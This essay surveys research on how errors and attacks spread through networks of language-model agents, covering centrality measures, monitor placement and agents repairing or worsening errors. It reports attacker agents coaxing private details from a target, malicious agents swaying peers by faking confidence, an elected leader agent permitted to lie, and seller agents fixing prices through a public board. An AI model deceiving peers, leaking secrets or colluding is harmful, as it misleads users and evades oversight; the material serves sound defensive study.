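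The success rate per link also ignores how many links there are. Suppose each link has a 1% chance of carrying an error. With a success rate of 35% on the chain's 4 links and 10% on the mesh's 20, we would expect errors to ruin 1.4 results per 100 runs in the chain and 2.0 in the mesh. By this measure, the mesh is worse even in Li and colleagues' data.

The effect of extra links also depends on what they carry. In customer service, they can carry records that the receiving agent couldn't otherwise see. Shen and colleagues' agents all had the same question, so extra links added opinions but no new facts about the case. A weak model that reads a confident wrong answer may then be more likely to adopt it than to correct it.

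In a later test with GPT-4o, Shen and colleagues inserted a hostile prompt into one agent, and accuracy in chains and trees fell by up to 11.8%. A chain gives each later agent a chance to drop the error, but it offers few routes around a bad agent.

Density may matter less than the attacker's position. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, an attacker placed at random in the star would succeed about 31% of the time, because five of the six positions are outer ones. That is close to the 33% in the fully connected graph, which has three times as many links. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) likewise shows that the effect of an error depends on the graph, where the error enters, and which agent's output one reads.

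### Private data

More links between agents can help them correct a false claim but can't undo the disclosure of a secret. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied such disclosures in *Topology Matters*. They gave a target agent a made-up private document with details such as names, dates and identification numbers. An attacker agent tried to get these details by presenting its questions as necessary for the group's task. The agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, and the researchers measured the share of the details that appeared in the attacker's last message.

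Among six agents running on Llama-3.1-70B, an average of 25.3% of the details leaked in the fully connected graph and 13.0% in the chain. Distance explains much of this difference. When the target was at one end of the chain, leakage fell by about half with each additional link between the two agents.

| Links between target and attacker in the chain | Details leaked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
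| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

This pattern is close to what Katz's measure assumes with α = 0.5, where each further link halves a route's weight. Katz's measure also adds up the weights of separate routes, but these results show little sign of that effect. In a ring, two agents on opposite sides have two routes of three links each, and 6.1% leaked between them. In the chain, agents three links apart have only one route, and 3.5% to 6.4% leaked between them.

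The hub of a star seems risky mainly because it is one link away from every other agent. An attacker at the hub obtained 26.0% of the details from a target at an outer position, which is similar to the leakage between neighbours in other graphs. An attacker at an outer position obtained 30.8% from the hub but only 12.8% from another outer agent. Its average over all possible targets was about 16%, lower than the hub attacker's.

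Differences of a few percentage points in leakage may be noise, because reported leakage ranged from 22.4% to 27.6% across pairs of agents in the fully connected graph, where all pairs are in equivalent positions. The model also matters more than the graph. On GPT-4o, average leakage among six agents was 2% to 5% in every graph. Almost all leakage occurred in the first three or four rounds, so a monitor that starts later would miss most of it.

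A monitor for secrets belongs close to the agent that holds them, no matter how well that agent can check what it reads. An operator concerned only about false claims might add links to give agents more evidence, but those links would also shorten the routes private data can travel.

### Direct tests of the named measures

No published study appears to have compared how well PageRank, betweenness and k-shell decomposition predict the harm from each agent's errors, using the same agents for all three. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) calculates all three for agents on Moltbook, but uses them to describe the network, not to predict how errors spread.

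The closest comparison is by Giloni and colleagues, who ranked agents by betweenness and eigenvector centrality and checked the rankings against the results of intervening on the agents. Their own method, which also uses interventions, did better than both centrality measures overall and in workflows where an orchestrator or router decides which agents act. In fixed sequences, eigenvector centrality did better than their method on several metrics. Agents near the end of a sequence had more influence on the output, so even a crude measure of position can do well there. The test measured influence on the final output, which includes harmless changes as well as errors.

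Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, tested whether centrality helps decide where to place monitors. They ranked agents by the sum of their degree, betweenness and closeness, and checked the top 30%. One of the six agents was malicious, and the tasks were common-sense questions. The table shows the system's accuracy in per cent.

| Graph | No checks | Random 30% | Most central 30% | All agents |
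|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 67.9 | 87.7 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| Star | 68.7 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.1 |
| Tree | 65.3 | 86.4 | 89.3 | 90.2 |
| Ring | 65.4 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 87.4 |
| Everyone writes to everyone | 68.8 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.4 |

In the chain, star and tree, using centrality to choose which agents to check gained 3 to 5 points over random choice. In the ring and the fully connected graph, where all agents are equally central, it gained almost nothing. Even in the chain, star and tree, random checks achieved 77–88% of the improvement. One reason may be that when the checkers find an error, they trace it back through the upstream agents, so they can catch a malicious agent they didn't originally select.

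Position helped more in Wang and colleagues' tests than in Li and colleagues' graph-only ranking, perhaps because the two studies measure success differently. Li and colleagues count an attack as covered only if it enters at a chosen link. Wang and colleagues' method also benefits when an error that started elsewhere passes through a chosen agent, which betweenness is better suited to predict. But because they add three measures together, we can't tell from their results which one accounts for the improvement.

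A simpler position formula, in *ValueFlow* (2026), correlated with measured influence at 0.67 in a mesh but −0.23 in a star, so a formula that works on one graph may not work on another. K-shell decomposition gives every agent in a chain, ring, hub or mesh the same score, so a proper comparison would also need larger or less regular workflows than most of those tested so far.

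## What agents do to the errors they receive

In the infection model, a false claim that crosses a link arrives unchanged. Language-model agents write new text based on what they receive, so an error can change at every step. Suppose researcher R1 in the medical workflow reports a maximum dose of 40 mg when the right figure is 4 mg. The synthesiser may copy the 40 mg, soften it to "up to 40 mg in some patients", or elaborate it with an invented reason why the dose is so high. It may also find the figure implausible and repair it, or replace it with another wrong figure, such as 14 mg. Someone who counted only the agents that repeat "40 mg" would mistake this new error for a recovery.

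The communication graph is the same in all of these cases, so predicting which one will happen requires evidence about the agents.

### Repair and harm

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) measures how often agents correct each other. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. All three see the question. The 673 questions cover exam subjects, logic and code, and all are multiple choice, so the answer after each agent is either right or wrong. An agent repairs an error if it receives a wrong answer and gives the right one, and does harm if it replaces the right answer with a wrong one.

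The table shows repairs and harms as percentages for three models, all now old.

| Model | Executor: repair | Executor: harm | Critic: repair | Critic: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.27 | 0.25 | 2.66 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.01 | 0.25 | 3.04 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o | 2.28 | 1.33 | 5.20 | 0.89 |

The repair rates look low because they appear to be shares of all questions, including those with no error to repair. As planner, GPT-4o got about 40% of the exam questions wrong. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic, only 9% of the final answers were wrong, so they must have repaired roughly three-quarters of the planner's errors.

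The rates also depend on whose errors an agent received. When Claude was the executor, it followed GPT-4o, the weakest planner, in one of its three pipelines. Gemini followed only Claude and itself, so it had fewer errors to repair, and Gemini had made some of those itself in the previous step.

Harm has no counterpart in the infection model, where an agent that receives only correct messages stays correct. To include it, let r be the chance that an agent repairs an incoming error and h the chance that it spoils a correct input. If the input is wrong with probability e, the output is wrong with probability

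e′ = (1 − r)e + h(1 − e).

An agent gives a wrong output with probability 1 − r if its input is wrong and h if its input is right. A wrong input therefore changes the chance of a wrong output by 1 − r − h, and after n such agents in a chain, the change is (1 − r − h)<sup>n</sup>. With r = 0.5 and h = 0.02, a mistake by the first agent raises the chance of a wrong answer by 48 percentage points after one more agent but by only 11 after three. In a long chain, the error rate settles at h/(r + h), here about 4%, whether or not the first agent was right. The later an error enters such a chain, the more it raises the chance of a wrong final answer, whereas outgoing Katz centrality ranks earlier agents higher.

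Barrak nevertheless concludes that the planner matters most, because most wrong final answers go back to a planner error that the other agents failed to repair. This mainly shows that most errors start with the planner, which makes the first attempt at every question, whereas executors spoiled a correct answer at most 1.33% of the time. It doesn't follow that an error by the planner is more damaging than one by the critic, whose answer is final.

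### Drift under repeated rewriting

Unlike multiple-choice answers, news stories can become vaguer or more exaggerated. In *Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models*, Maurya, Shukla and colleagues (2025) passed ten short news articles along chains of 30 GPT-4o agents, each of which rewrote the version it received from the one before. The agents had personas, such as a medical expert, a young parent or a lifestyle influencer. A separate auditor model wrote ten factual questions about each article and, after every rewrite, counted how many it could no longer answer correctly from the text. Each chain's score, from 0 to 10, is the average of these counts over the 30 rewrites.

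When all 30 agents in a chain had the same persona, the number of facts they lost depended heavily on the persona. Investigative journalists, politically neutral news agencies, and medical and technology experts lost fewer than two of the ten facts on average, while young parents lost 5.5. In the worst chains, losses typically jumped between the fifth and ninth rewrites and then stayed high. Every chain had the same graph, so no centrality measure could have predicted these differences.

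Mixed chains did worse. Maurya and colleagues call a chain's result "propaganda" if its score is above 3. With a single persona per chain, 31% of the results fell into this tier. With randomly mixed personas, 85% did. A likely reason is that an agent sees only the previous version, so once a fact has disappeared, a later agent can restore it only by guessing. Thirty random personas will nearly always include several that distort the story, and a careful journalist who comes after them preserves their distortions along with the facts that are left. (In a few mixed chains, the number of lost facts fell from five back to one or zero. These may be lucky guesses or mistakes by the auditor.)

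The number of facts lost also depended on the story's content. Mixed chains lost an average of 8.1 facts from a technology story but only 1.2 from one of the education stories.

"Propaganda" is a strong word for these results, because a rewrite that omits a fact scores the same as one that falsifies it. The personas were also instructed to write with a slant; the left-wing persona, for instance, was told to highlight economic inequality. Most agents in workflows have no such instructions, so they probably drift more slowly.

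### Whether an agent can rebuild what it needs

Every agent in the multiple-choice pipeline could reread the question, but only the first agent in each news chain could read the article. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, by Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), tests whether this explains the different results. Re-derivability is how much of what an agent needs it can rebuild from the original task instead of from its predecessor's message. It would also help explain why Li and colleagues' false messages did more damage in customer service than in debates, where every agent had the question.

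The experiment uses a chain of four agents that solves arithmetic word problems. The first extracts the relevant information, the next sets up the calculation, another computes the result and the last formats the answer. Normally, each agent after the first sees only its predecessor's message. The researchers added a false step and a wrong answer to the first agent's output. They then showed the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later agents, starting with the one directly after the fault. The agents, links, fault and 120 problems stayed the same. They also ran every version without the fault, which gives the share of accuracy retained:

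retention = accuracy with the fault / accuracy without it.

These are the results for their main model, Qwen3-14B.

| Later agents that see the problem | Accuracy with fault | Accuracy without fault | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.8% | 56.7% | 0.368 |
| 1 | 53.3% | 70.0% | 0.762 |
| 2 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 0.692 |
| 3 | 60.0% | 86.7% | 0.692 |

Retention falls slightly in the third row only because accuracy without the fault rises faster than accuracy with it. Most of the benefit comes from showing the problem to the first agent after the fault. This added about 60 tokens per problem (a token is a word or part of one) to a total of about 920. Two other models improved similarly, Qwen3-8B from 0.289 to 0.711 and Phi-4 from 0.230 to 0.707. Every row uses the same chain as its communication graph, so each agent's centrality scores don't change.

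A longer prompt might help regardless of its content. To rule this out, Bu and colleagues replaced some or all of the problem's words with blanks, keeping the prompt nearly the same length. With every word blanked out, accuracy under the fault was 19.2%, about the same as when the prompt omitted the problem. The chain reaches 86.7% accuracy without a fault, and the share of this it retained under the fault rose from 0.221 with no words visible to 0.433 with half of them and 0.692 with all of them. On Phi-4, the fully blanked prompt gave much worse results than the readable one, even though it was slightly longer.

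Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. It had little accuracy to lose even without the fault, which makes it look like the most robust of the four models. Its retention was 0.667 when no later agent saw the problem and 0.957 when all did. In the first case, it solved only 20.0% of the problems without the fault and 13.3% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, the chain without the fault solved 38.3%, fewer than the 51.7% that Llama solved in a single call.

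Seeing the problem can also help when there is no error to repair. On Qwen3-14B, it added 39 percentage points with the fault and 30 without it. The gain without the fault probably occurs because the chain loses information even when nothing goes wrong. The 9-point difference between the gains has a 95% interval from −2.5 to 20.8, so this result alone is weak evidence of repair. The evidence is stronger on Phi-4, where seeing the problem added 39 points with the fault and nothing without it, and in a three-agent version of the chain, where Qwen3-14B gained 43 points with the fault and nothing without it.

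Showing every agent all earlier messages but not the problem didn't have the same effect. Qwen3-14B's retention was only 0.277, because the history included the faulty first message. Many real systems pass on the task as well as the messages, so they are less fragile than the strictest version of this chain.

A reviewer's usefulness also depends on whether it can see the problem. Bu and colleagues added an inspector agent to the faulty chain. On both Qwen models, an inspector that couldn't see the problem did not change the correctness of any of the 120 answers. One that could see it raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 20.8% to 81.7%. When the chain had no fault, an inspector that couldn't see the problem reduced Phi-4's accuracy from 82.5% to 63.3%. An inspector in the same position can therefore repair most errors, repair none or add new ones.

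An agent that can solve a task won't necessarily ignore a wrong message. When all later agents on Phi-4 could see the problem, accuracy was 58.3% with the faulty first message and 82.5% when filler of the same length replaced it. In another task, moving around a grid, Qwen3-14B solved every case without the fault and 2.5% with it. Letting the later agents see the original task raised this only to 22.5%.

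The filler can also affect the result, which matters when masking links to measure their importance. On Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 60.0% with the faulty message, 57.5% with a one-line filler and 40.8% with a long one, though neither filler had any useful content.

Finally, the researchers moved the fault along the chain, with each agent seeing only its predecessor's message. Accuracy on Qwen3-14B was 20.8% with the fault at the first agent, 20.0% at the second, 32.5% at the third and 1.7% at the last. Betweenness ranks the two middle agents highest, and outgoing Katz ranks the first agent highest and the last one lowest, so neither matches the order of damage. The fault did the most damage at the last agent, as the repair formula predicts, but the formula doesn't explain why it did the least at the third.

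These models are small, and the researchers switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some can do before answering. Stronger models may more often rebuild what they need.

### When most agents are wrong

If agents can solve the task themselves, even a majority of bad agents may fail to mislead them. When Zheng and colleagues made six of seven agents "malicious", the group still answered mathematics problems correctly 70–90% of the time on every graph they tried. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the group was right 90% of the time in a layered graph but only 20% in a chain and 10% in a star with a malicious hub.

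However, the weaker model behind the malicious agents was often right about mathematics. On average, 63–71% of the seven agents had the correct answer before exchanging any messages. Even if the good agent was always right, the other six must have been right on more than half of the problems. The agents therefore withstood a majority that was labeled malicious but usually didn't agree on a wrong answer. On the questions that only sound dangerous, 23–34% of agents were right at the start, so most were wrong, and the graph made a large difference.

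Zheng and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which only the good agent was right at the start. The group still chose the right answer to all ten questions of each type, on every graph. It used a probe, a small classifier trained to estimate from a model's internal activity whether its answer is right, and took the answer with the highest estimate. This shows that a good check can overrule a wrong majority, but not that the agents resisted the majority by themselves. In a star with a malicious hub, only 29% of the individual agents ended up with the right answer. When the group used the agents' stated confidence instead of the probe, it was right on 20–40% of the questions that sound dangerous.

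A dishonest agent can also easily sway others by overstating its confidence. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this on 30 commonsense questions with four strong agents (GPT-5), two weak ones and one attacker that always reported full confidence. When every agent sent messages to every other agent, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%.

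Lee and colleagues then let each receiving agent score the incoming answers itself. Each agent ignored up to three of the lowest-scoring answers, if they scored below its own, and revised its answer using the rest. With this rule, the strong agents' accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%.

The rule also determined how much harm extra links did. Under the stated-confidence rule, the strong agents ended at 39% in a sparser graph and 17% in the fully connected one, where the attacker could reach everyone directly. When receivers scored the answers themselves, the strong agents ended between 78% and 82% in all three graphs tested.

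### Susceptibility as a number

*ValueFlow* measures how far an agent's output moves with the messages it reads. Its agents answer yes-or-no questions about 56 human values, such as equality or national security, and a judge model scores how strongly each answer supports the value, from 0 to 10. One agent reads five other agents' answers before writing its own. The researchers push some of the five towards an extreme and repeat this with different mixtures. They then fit a straight line,

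y = βx̄ + c,

where x̄ is the average score of the answers the agent read and y is the score of its own answer. The slope β is the agent's susceptibility (it is unrelated to the transmission rate β in the infection model). An agent with β = 0 ignores the others, and one with β = 1 moves as far as their average does.

Over all 56 values, β averaged 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.41 for GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and 0.61 for Gemma3-27B. If one of the five answers moves by 5 points, the average moves by 1, so the agent's own answer moves by about 0.3 to 0.6 points, depending on the model.

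Susceptibility varied even more between values than between models. For Qwen3-8B, it was 1.05 for preserving one's public image but 0.28 for another value. Values concerned with other people's welfare, such as equality and honesty, were generally harder to shift than those concerned with status or excitement. So an operator who measures an agent's susceptibility on one subject can't assume it holds for another.

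The slope, β, was also generally higher for agents told to give others' views a high weight and for agents whose neighbours expressed the same value in more varied ways. A confident tone without supporting content moved answers by 1.9 points, compared with 6.1 when the answers also expressed the value.

If the whole first layer shifts and each agent reads everyone in the layer before it, the slope β predicts how quickly the shift fades, because each further layer multiplies it by β. After four further layers, 92% of the shift should remain with β = 0.98, 12% with β = 0.59 and less than 1% with β = 0.28. In *ValueFlow*'s experiment with three such values, the shift with the highest β persisted through the layers, while the one with the lowest faded almost at once.

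In a writing workflow, shifts persisted better than these slopes suggest. A planner wrote an outline, a drafter turned it into a short opinion piece, and a reviser polished it. Only the planner was told to hold a certain value, either detachment from worldly concerns or national security. A judge scored each text from 1 to 7 for how strongly it supported that value.

| Value and condition | Outline | Draft | Final text |
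|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment, no instruction | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment, planner instructed | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security, no instruction | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security, planner instructed | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

For national security, the measured β was 0.81, so the 3-point shift should have shrunk to about 2 points after two more agents. It didn't shrink at all. The scale stops at 7, which could hide some softening. Another possible explanation is that the drafter's job was to follow the outline and the reviser's was to add no new claims, so neither had a reason to treat the planner's opinion as an error. The essay topic also included nothing they could check it against.

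### Adding susceptibility to a position score

*ValueFlow* also tests whether susceptibility and position together predict the effect on the whole system. The researchers add slanted answers to one agent's input and measure how far the outputs move, relative to the size of the intended shift. They compare this with the formula

predicted effect of agent v = βR(v) / (1 + in(v)),

where R(v) is v's reachability, the share of output agents that its messages can reach, and in(v) is its in-degree. The division reflects dilution, because an agent that reads many other messages should give the slanted ones less weight.

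The formula explained 12% of the variation in the measured effect across 144 combinations of value, graph and position, all on Qwen3-8B. The correlation was 0.67 in a mesh, 0.52 in a chain and −0.23 in a star. It may be negative in the star because the formula gives a hub a low score for reading many agents, although a disturbance at the hub had a large effect.

The formula has two other weaknesses as a guide to errors. It includes β only once, however many agents still have to pass the error on. The dilution also applies only to errors that an agent reads, because if the agent makes the mistake itself, its other inputs come too late to dilute it. In the medical workflow, the output writer is the only output and every other agent can reach it, so R = 1 for all of them. With the same β everywhere, the planner scores β, each researcher and the verifier β/2, and the synthesiser β/3. The synthesiser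 scores lowest, although its draft goes straight to the output writer.

Even the average effect on the outputs can hide a larger effect on one agent. In a smaller set of 60 combinations, the output agent that moved furthest moved 2.4 times as far as the average one. If only one of several output agents can issue a refund, the operator needs to know how far that agent moved.

The type of error matters too. Bu and colleagues tested a position score related to Katz's measure on 30 graphs whose agents solved mathematics problems. Higher scores were associated with less retained accuracy when the researchers introduced reasoning errors (a rank correlation of −0.50), but the correlation was close to zero for random noise and for agents that drifted from their roles. Most of the graphs retained nearly all their accuracy, so there was little variation for any score to predict.

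### The medical workflow with unequal agents

Giving each agent its own rate of keeping errors can completely change a ranking. Suppose each incoming error survives independently, with probability 0.2 at the synthesiser S, which can check what it reads, and 0.9 at every other agent. These rates are invented.

If the error starts at S, it can reach the output writer O directly, with probability 0.9, or through the verifier V, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The answer is right only if both routes fail, so the chance that it is wrong is

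1 − (1 − 0.9)(1 − 0.81) = 0.98.

An error that starts at V crosses only one link, so its chance of getting through is 0.90. An error that starts at researcher R1 must first get past S, so its chance is 0.2 × 0.98 ≈ 0.20.

An error from the planner P can reach S by two paths, one through each researcher. Each path transmits the error with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so S ends up wrong with probability 1 − (1 − 0.18)² = 0.33. Multiplying by 0.98 gives 0.32.

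| Where the error starts | Chance that O is wrong if all agents keep 0.9 | Chance that O is wrong if S keeps 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesiser S | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Planner P | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Verifier V | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Researcher R1 or R2 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

V, whose betweenness is 0, now ranks far above P, which came first on outgoing Katz and reversed PageRank. The links are the same, and only S's ability to check what it reads has changed. V overtakes P once S keeps fewer than about 79% of incoming errors. S stays at 0.98 because checking incoming messages doesn't protect O from S's own mistakes.

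The calculation may understate the danger from P, because S may trust a mistake more when both researchers repeat it. Suppose S keeps an error with probability 0.2 when only one researcher reports it but 0.9 when both do. Both researchers are wrong with probability 0.81, and exactly one is wrong with probability 0.18. S is therefore wrong with probability 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.77, and the chance that an error from P ruins the answer rises from 0.32 to 0.75, which is still below the 0.90 for V.

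The calculation also ignores a verifier's main purpose, which is to warn O about a bad draft. Suppose V sees the original question and catches 80% of S's errors, and O keeps a flagged error with probability 0.2. When V misses an error, V repeats it, and O is wrong with probability 0.99. An error that starts at S then makes the final answer wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.36. If O still accepts 90% of V's own mistakes, V becomes the most critical agent upstream of O.

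## Links and influence that change during a run

The calculations so far use one graph and one set of transmission rates for a whole run. That may be accurate enough for a fixed workflow in which each agent writes once. But some agents choose whom to work with, become harder to persuade as a discussion goes on, or affect each other through files and machines that the graph doesn't show as links. Recomputing a ranking from recent logs corrects some of these problems but hides others.

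### Agents that choose their own partners

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, grew networks from four unconnected agents over 100 steps. Each agent had only one of the five excerpts needed to answer a question, so it had a reason to seek partners. About half of the steps added a new agent. At every step, the software proposed three links. For each link, the sender wrote a paragraph to persuade the receiver to work with it. The receiver could refuse, or accept and decide how much text, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning effort to allow. These allowances set the link's weight, and later allowances added to it.

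Every network had two types of agent, which differed in model or role. The researchers scored a type's influence by dividing its outgoing communication by its incoming communication. Types with stronger models generally scored higher, but role could outweigh model strength. Agents told to explain gained more influence than agents told to verify, which might have corrected the explainers' errors. This happened even when the explainers ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and the verifiers on the stronger Gemini-3.5-Flash.

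Besides the agents' choices, the software contributed to this inequality by proposing links more often to types that already communicated more. With the study's settings, in the long run a type with half of the agents but 70% of the incoming communication would be the receiver on about 66% of the links proposed between existing agents. The prompts also named each agent's role and model, so a receiver could favour a model by name.

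To see how errors spread, the researchers froze each finished network and let its agents exchange messages for five rounds. They report that false answers from central agents spread faster and further, while those from peripheral ones often stayed contained. They give no figures for this difference, and their plots compare whole networks. The share of correct answers rose over the five rounds when the more reliable type of agent was central, and the share of false answers rose when the less reliable type was. Central agents also had larger allowances, so they may have spread more errors simply because others read more of their text, as with the hubs in the naming game.

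An operator can't rank such agents from the declared graph, because it lets every agent write to every other and so gives them all the same score. Recent logs help. Zhang and Krishnamurthy prove that, under certain assumptions, each type's share of communication settles at a stable value. Their equations predicted these shares over the 100 steps with an average error of 10–11%. Because the result covers types rather than individual agents, it supports ranking roles better than ranking agents.

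Totals over the whole run respond slowly to change. Every step adds the same amount of communication, so an agent that sent nothing for 100 steps and everything in the next ten would have only 9% of the total. In a window of the last ten steps, it would have 100%. The shorter window reacts faster, but it is noisier because it contains fewer messages.

### Elected leaders

A vote can change an agent's power immediately. Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, had eight agents share a renewable resource that collapses if they take too much. Four were candidates, with instructions that ranged from altruistic to competitive, and the other four voted. Each run had up to six cycles, each with an election. The winner's plan went into every agent's prompt, and only the winner saw how much each agent had taken. The winner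 reported these figures to the group, and in some runs its instructions allowed it to lie.

The researchers computed centrality from the group's discussions, with a link from A to B whenever A named B or nominated B to speak next. Prosocial candidates, who aim to maximise the group's reward, won most of the votes, while competitive ones often got none. In groups with one candidate of each kind, their weighted in-degrees were much closer than their votes, at 82.6 for prosocial candidates and 63.4 for competitive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In groups with more self-interested candidates, individualists lost the elections but had higher eigenvector centrality than the prosocial candidate.

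Who leads matters a great deal to the outcome. In separate GPT-4o runs with a permanent leader, the resource collapsed in all ten runs under a competitive leader, usually in the first cycle. Under a prosocial leader, it lasted all six cycles in nine runs out of ten. (The leader's plan was not the only cause. Competitive leaders took about 35 units per cycle for themselves, when roughly 6 per agent was sustainable.)

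Mentions measure attention, so naming an agent to criticise its plan raises its score as much as naming it in agreement. An operator could therefore identify the agent that now writes everyone's plan from the election result, but not by recomputing centrality from the latest discussion.

### Equal positions, unequal influence

Even when the links stay fixed, an agent's influence can depend on what it argues and how the prompt describes it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) studied debates between three copies of the same small model. Each agent read the other two, so all three had the same score on every centrality measure. The 2,400 questions covered knowledge, moral judgement and safety. In a control condition, each agent reconsidered its answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others.

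To find out which part of a message persuades, the researchers showed agents that disagreed with a peer either the peer's bare answer or its reasoning without the final answer line. They measured the odds that an agent would choose the peer's answer over its own. On Qwen3.5-9B, the bare answer typically multiplied these odds by 1.8 and the reasoning by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined effect. Across topics, this share ranged only from 66% on knowledge questions to 72% on safety. A log that records only which answer each agent sent would therefore omit most of what persuaded the receiver.

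The total amount of influence may change with the topic, even if the split between answer and reasoning stays stable. In *ValueFlow*, susceptibility varied widely with the value under discussion.

In another test, Batra and colleagues changed only the prompt's description of a message's source. The table shows the factor by which each change typically multiplied the odds in favour of the message, calculated from its average effect on the log odds.

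| Change in the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer has a strong track record instead of a poor one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Peer is a professor instead of a member of the public | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Peer's text appears as the agent's own earlier answer | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

If a system keeps a running score of each agent's accuracy and shows it to the others, influence could shift between rounds without any change to the links. A shared memory that doesn't record who wrote each note could also make a peer's claim more persuasive, if the agent reading the claim mistakes it for its own.

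Telling agents how they relate to each other can also change a team's results. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told agents, for example, that they trusted or distrusted one another, without changing who could message whom. On opinion questions, three-agent teams reached consensus more often when all the stated relations were positive than when all were negative. On factual questions, positive relations usually led to lower accuracy than prompts that didn't mention relations. Even telling agents that all their relations were neutral changed the results. After editing such prompts, an operator should treat older logs as evidence about a different system.

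Influence can also pass from one agent to another between questions. When three copies of a model in Batra and colleagues' study split two to one and later agreed, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. The agent in the minority may be a different one each time. Averaged over many questions, the three copies would correctly appear equally influential, but that average doesn't help an operator predict which agent's error the group will adopt next.

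An agent may have little influence on its group even when it has the decisive evidence. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the facts that favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups on the other Claude models tested did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A ranking based on past influence would give an agent with little influence a low score, even if the right choice depended on its message.

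### Why the latest rounds can mislead

In a debate, the early messages may settle the outcome. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, 94–99% of the groups that started divided were unanimous by round twelve, compared with about 36% in the control condition. By then, few agents still changed their answers. An operator who measured influence from the last three rounds would find almost none, although the agents had persuaded each other earlier. Complete logs of similar runs are more useful here than the latest rounds of the current run.

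The agents' own explanations are also an unreliable guide to what persuaded them. The researchers made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the agents that later changed their answer in a debate already chose the new one at this point, compared with 22% in the control condition. Their written reasoning may therefore justify a choice they had already made.

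### Opinions outside the starting range

Logs can also make it look as though an agent caused a change when it didn't. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) gave three agents a list of symptoms and asked them to estimate the probabilities of different diseases. In five further rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour in a one-way ring. In one run on Llama-3.1-70B, the agents began with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability they gave the correct disease, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93.

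The averaging model can't produce this, because it keeps every opinion within the range of the starting opinions. Letting agents hold on to their initial opinions doesn't help, because those are also in that range. If all three agents start at 0.60, they stay at 0.60.

Pokharel and Dantu therefore add a hidden belief b<sub>i</sub>, which they call an anchor. It pulls on agent i regardless of what its neighbour writes. In slightly different notation, their model is

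x<sub>i</sub>(t+1) = x<sub>i</sub>(t) + η[x<sub>j</sub>(t) − x<sub>i</sub>(t)] + κ<sub>i</sub>[b<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>i</sub>(t)],

where x<sub>j</sub> is the neighbour's opinion, η is the strength of the neighbour's pull and κ<sub>i</sub> is the strength of the anchor's. For Llama, κ averaged 0.34. If all agents started at 0.60 and had an anchor at 0.95 (an invented value), they would reach 0.72 after one round and 0.91 after five, without any agent persuading another.

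The evidence for anchors comes mainly from one model, as the researchers acknowledge. The probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the starting range in 77% of runs on Llama, but in only 23% on Qwen3-32B and 27% on gpt-oss-20b. This gap depends on the threshold. With a margin of 0.02, the probability left the range in about 75% of runs on all three models. When fitted to some runs and tested on others, the anchor model explained 44% of the variation in opinion changes for Llama, compared with about 5% for averaging. For Qwen and gpt-oss, it matched averaging or did worse.

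Agreement could also push opinions outside their starting range, because an agent that treats its neighbour's similar diagnosis as extra evidence has reason to become more confident than either agent was before. A control in which each agent reconsiders alone, like the one Batra and colleagues used, would help to distinguish this effect from that of an anchor.

Both explanations undermine the averaging model's influence shares, which divide the whole outcome among the agents' starting opinions. If anchors are responsible, an agent that moves towards its neighbour's answer might have moved there anyway. Newer logs would be just as ambiguous. To tell whether the neighbour's message caused the move, an operator has to find out what the agent would have written without it.

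### Influence without a drawn link

Agents can respond to each other through anything they share. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a pricing game. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

A graph of direct messages would have no links between these sellers. The listings board belongs in the communication graph, as any shared file does, but including it links every seller to every other. With eight sellers, that makes 56 links and gives them all the same centrality score. A more useful graph would need logs of which listings each agent read before it set a price.

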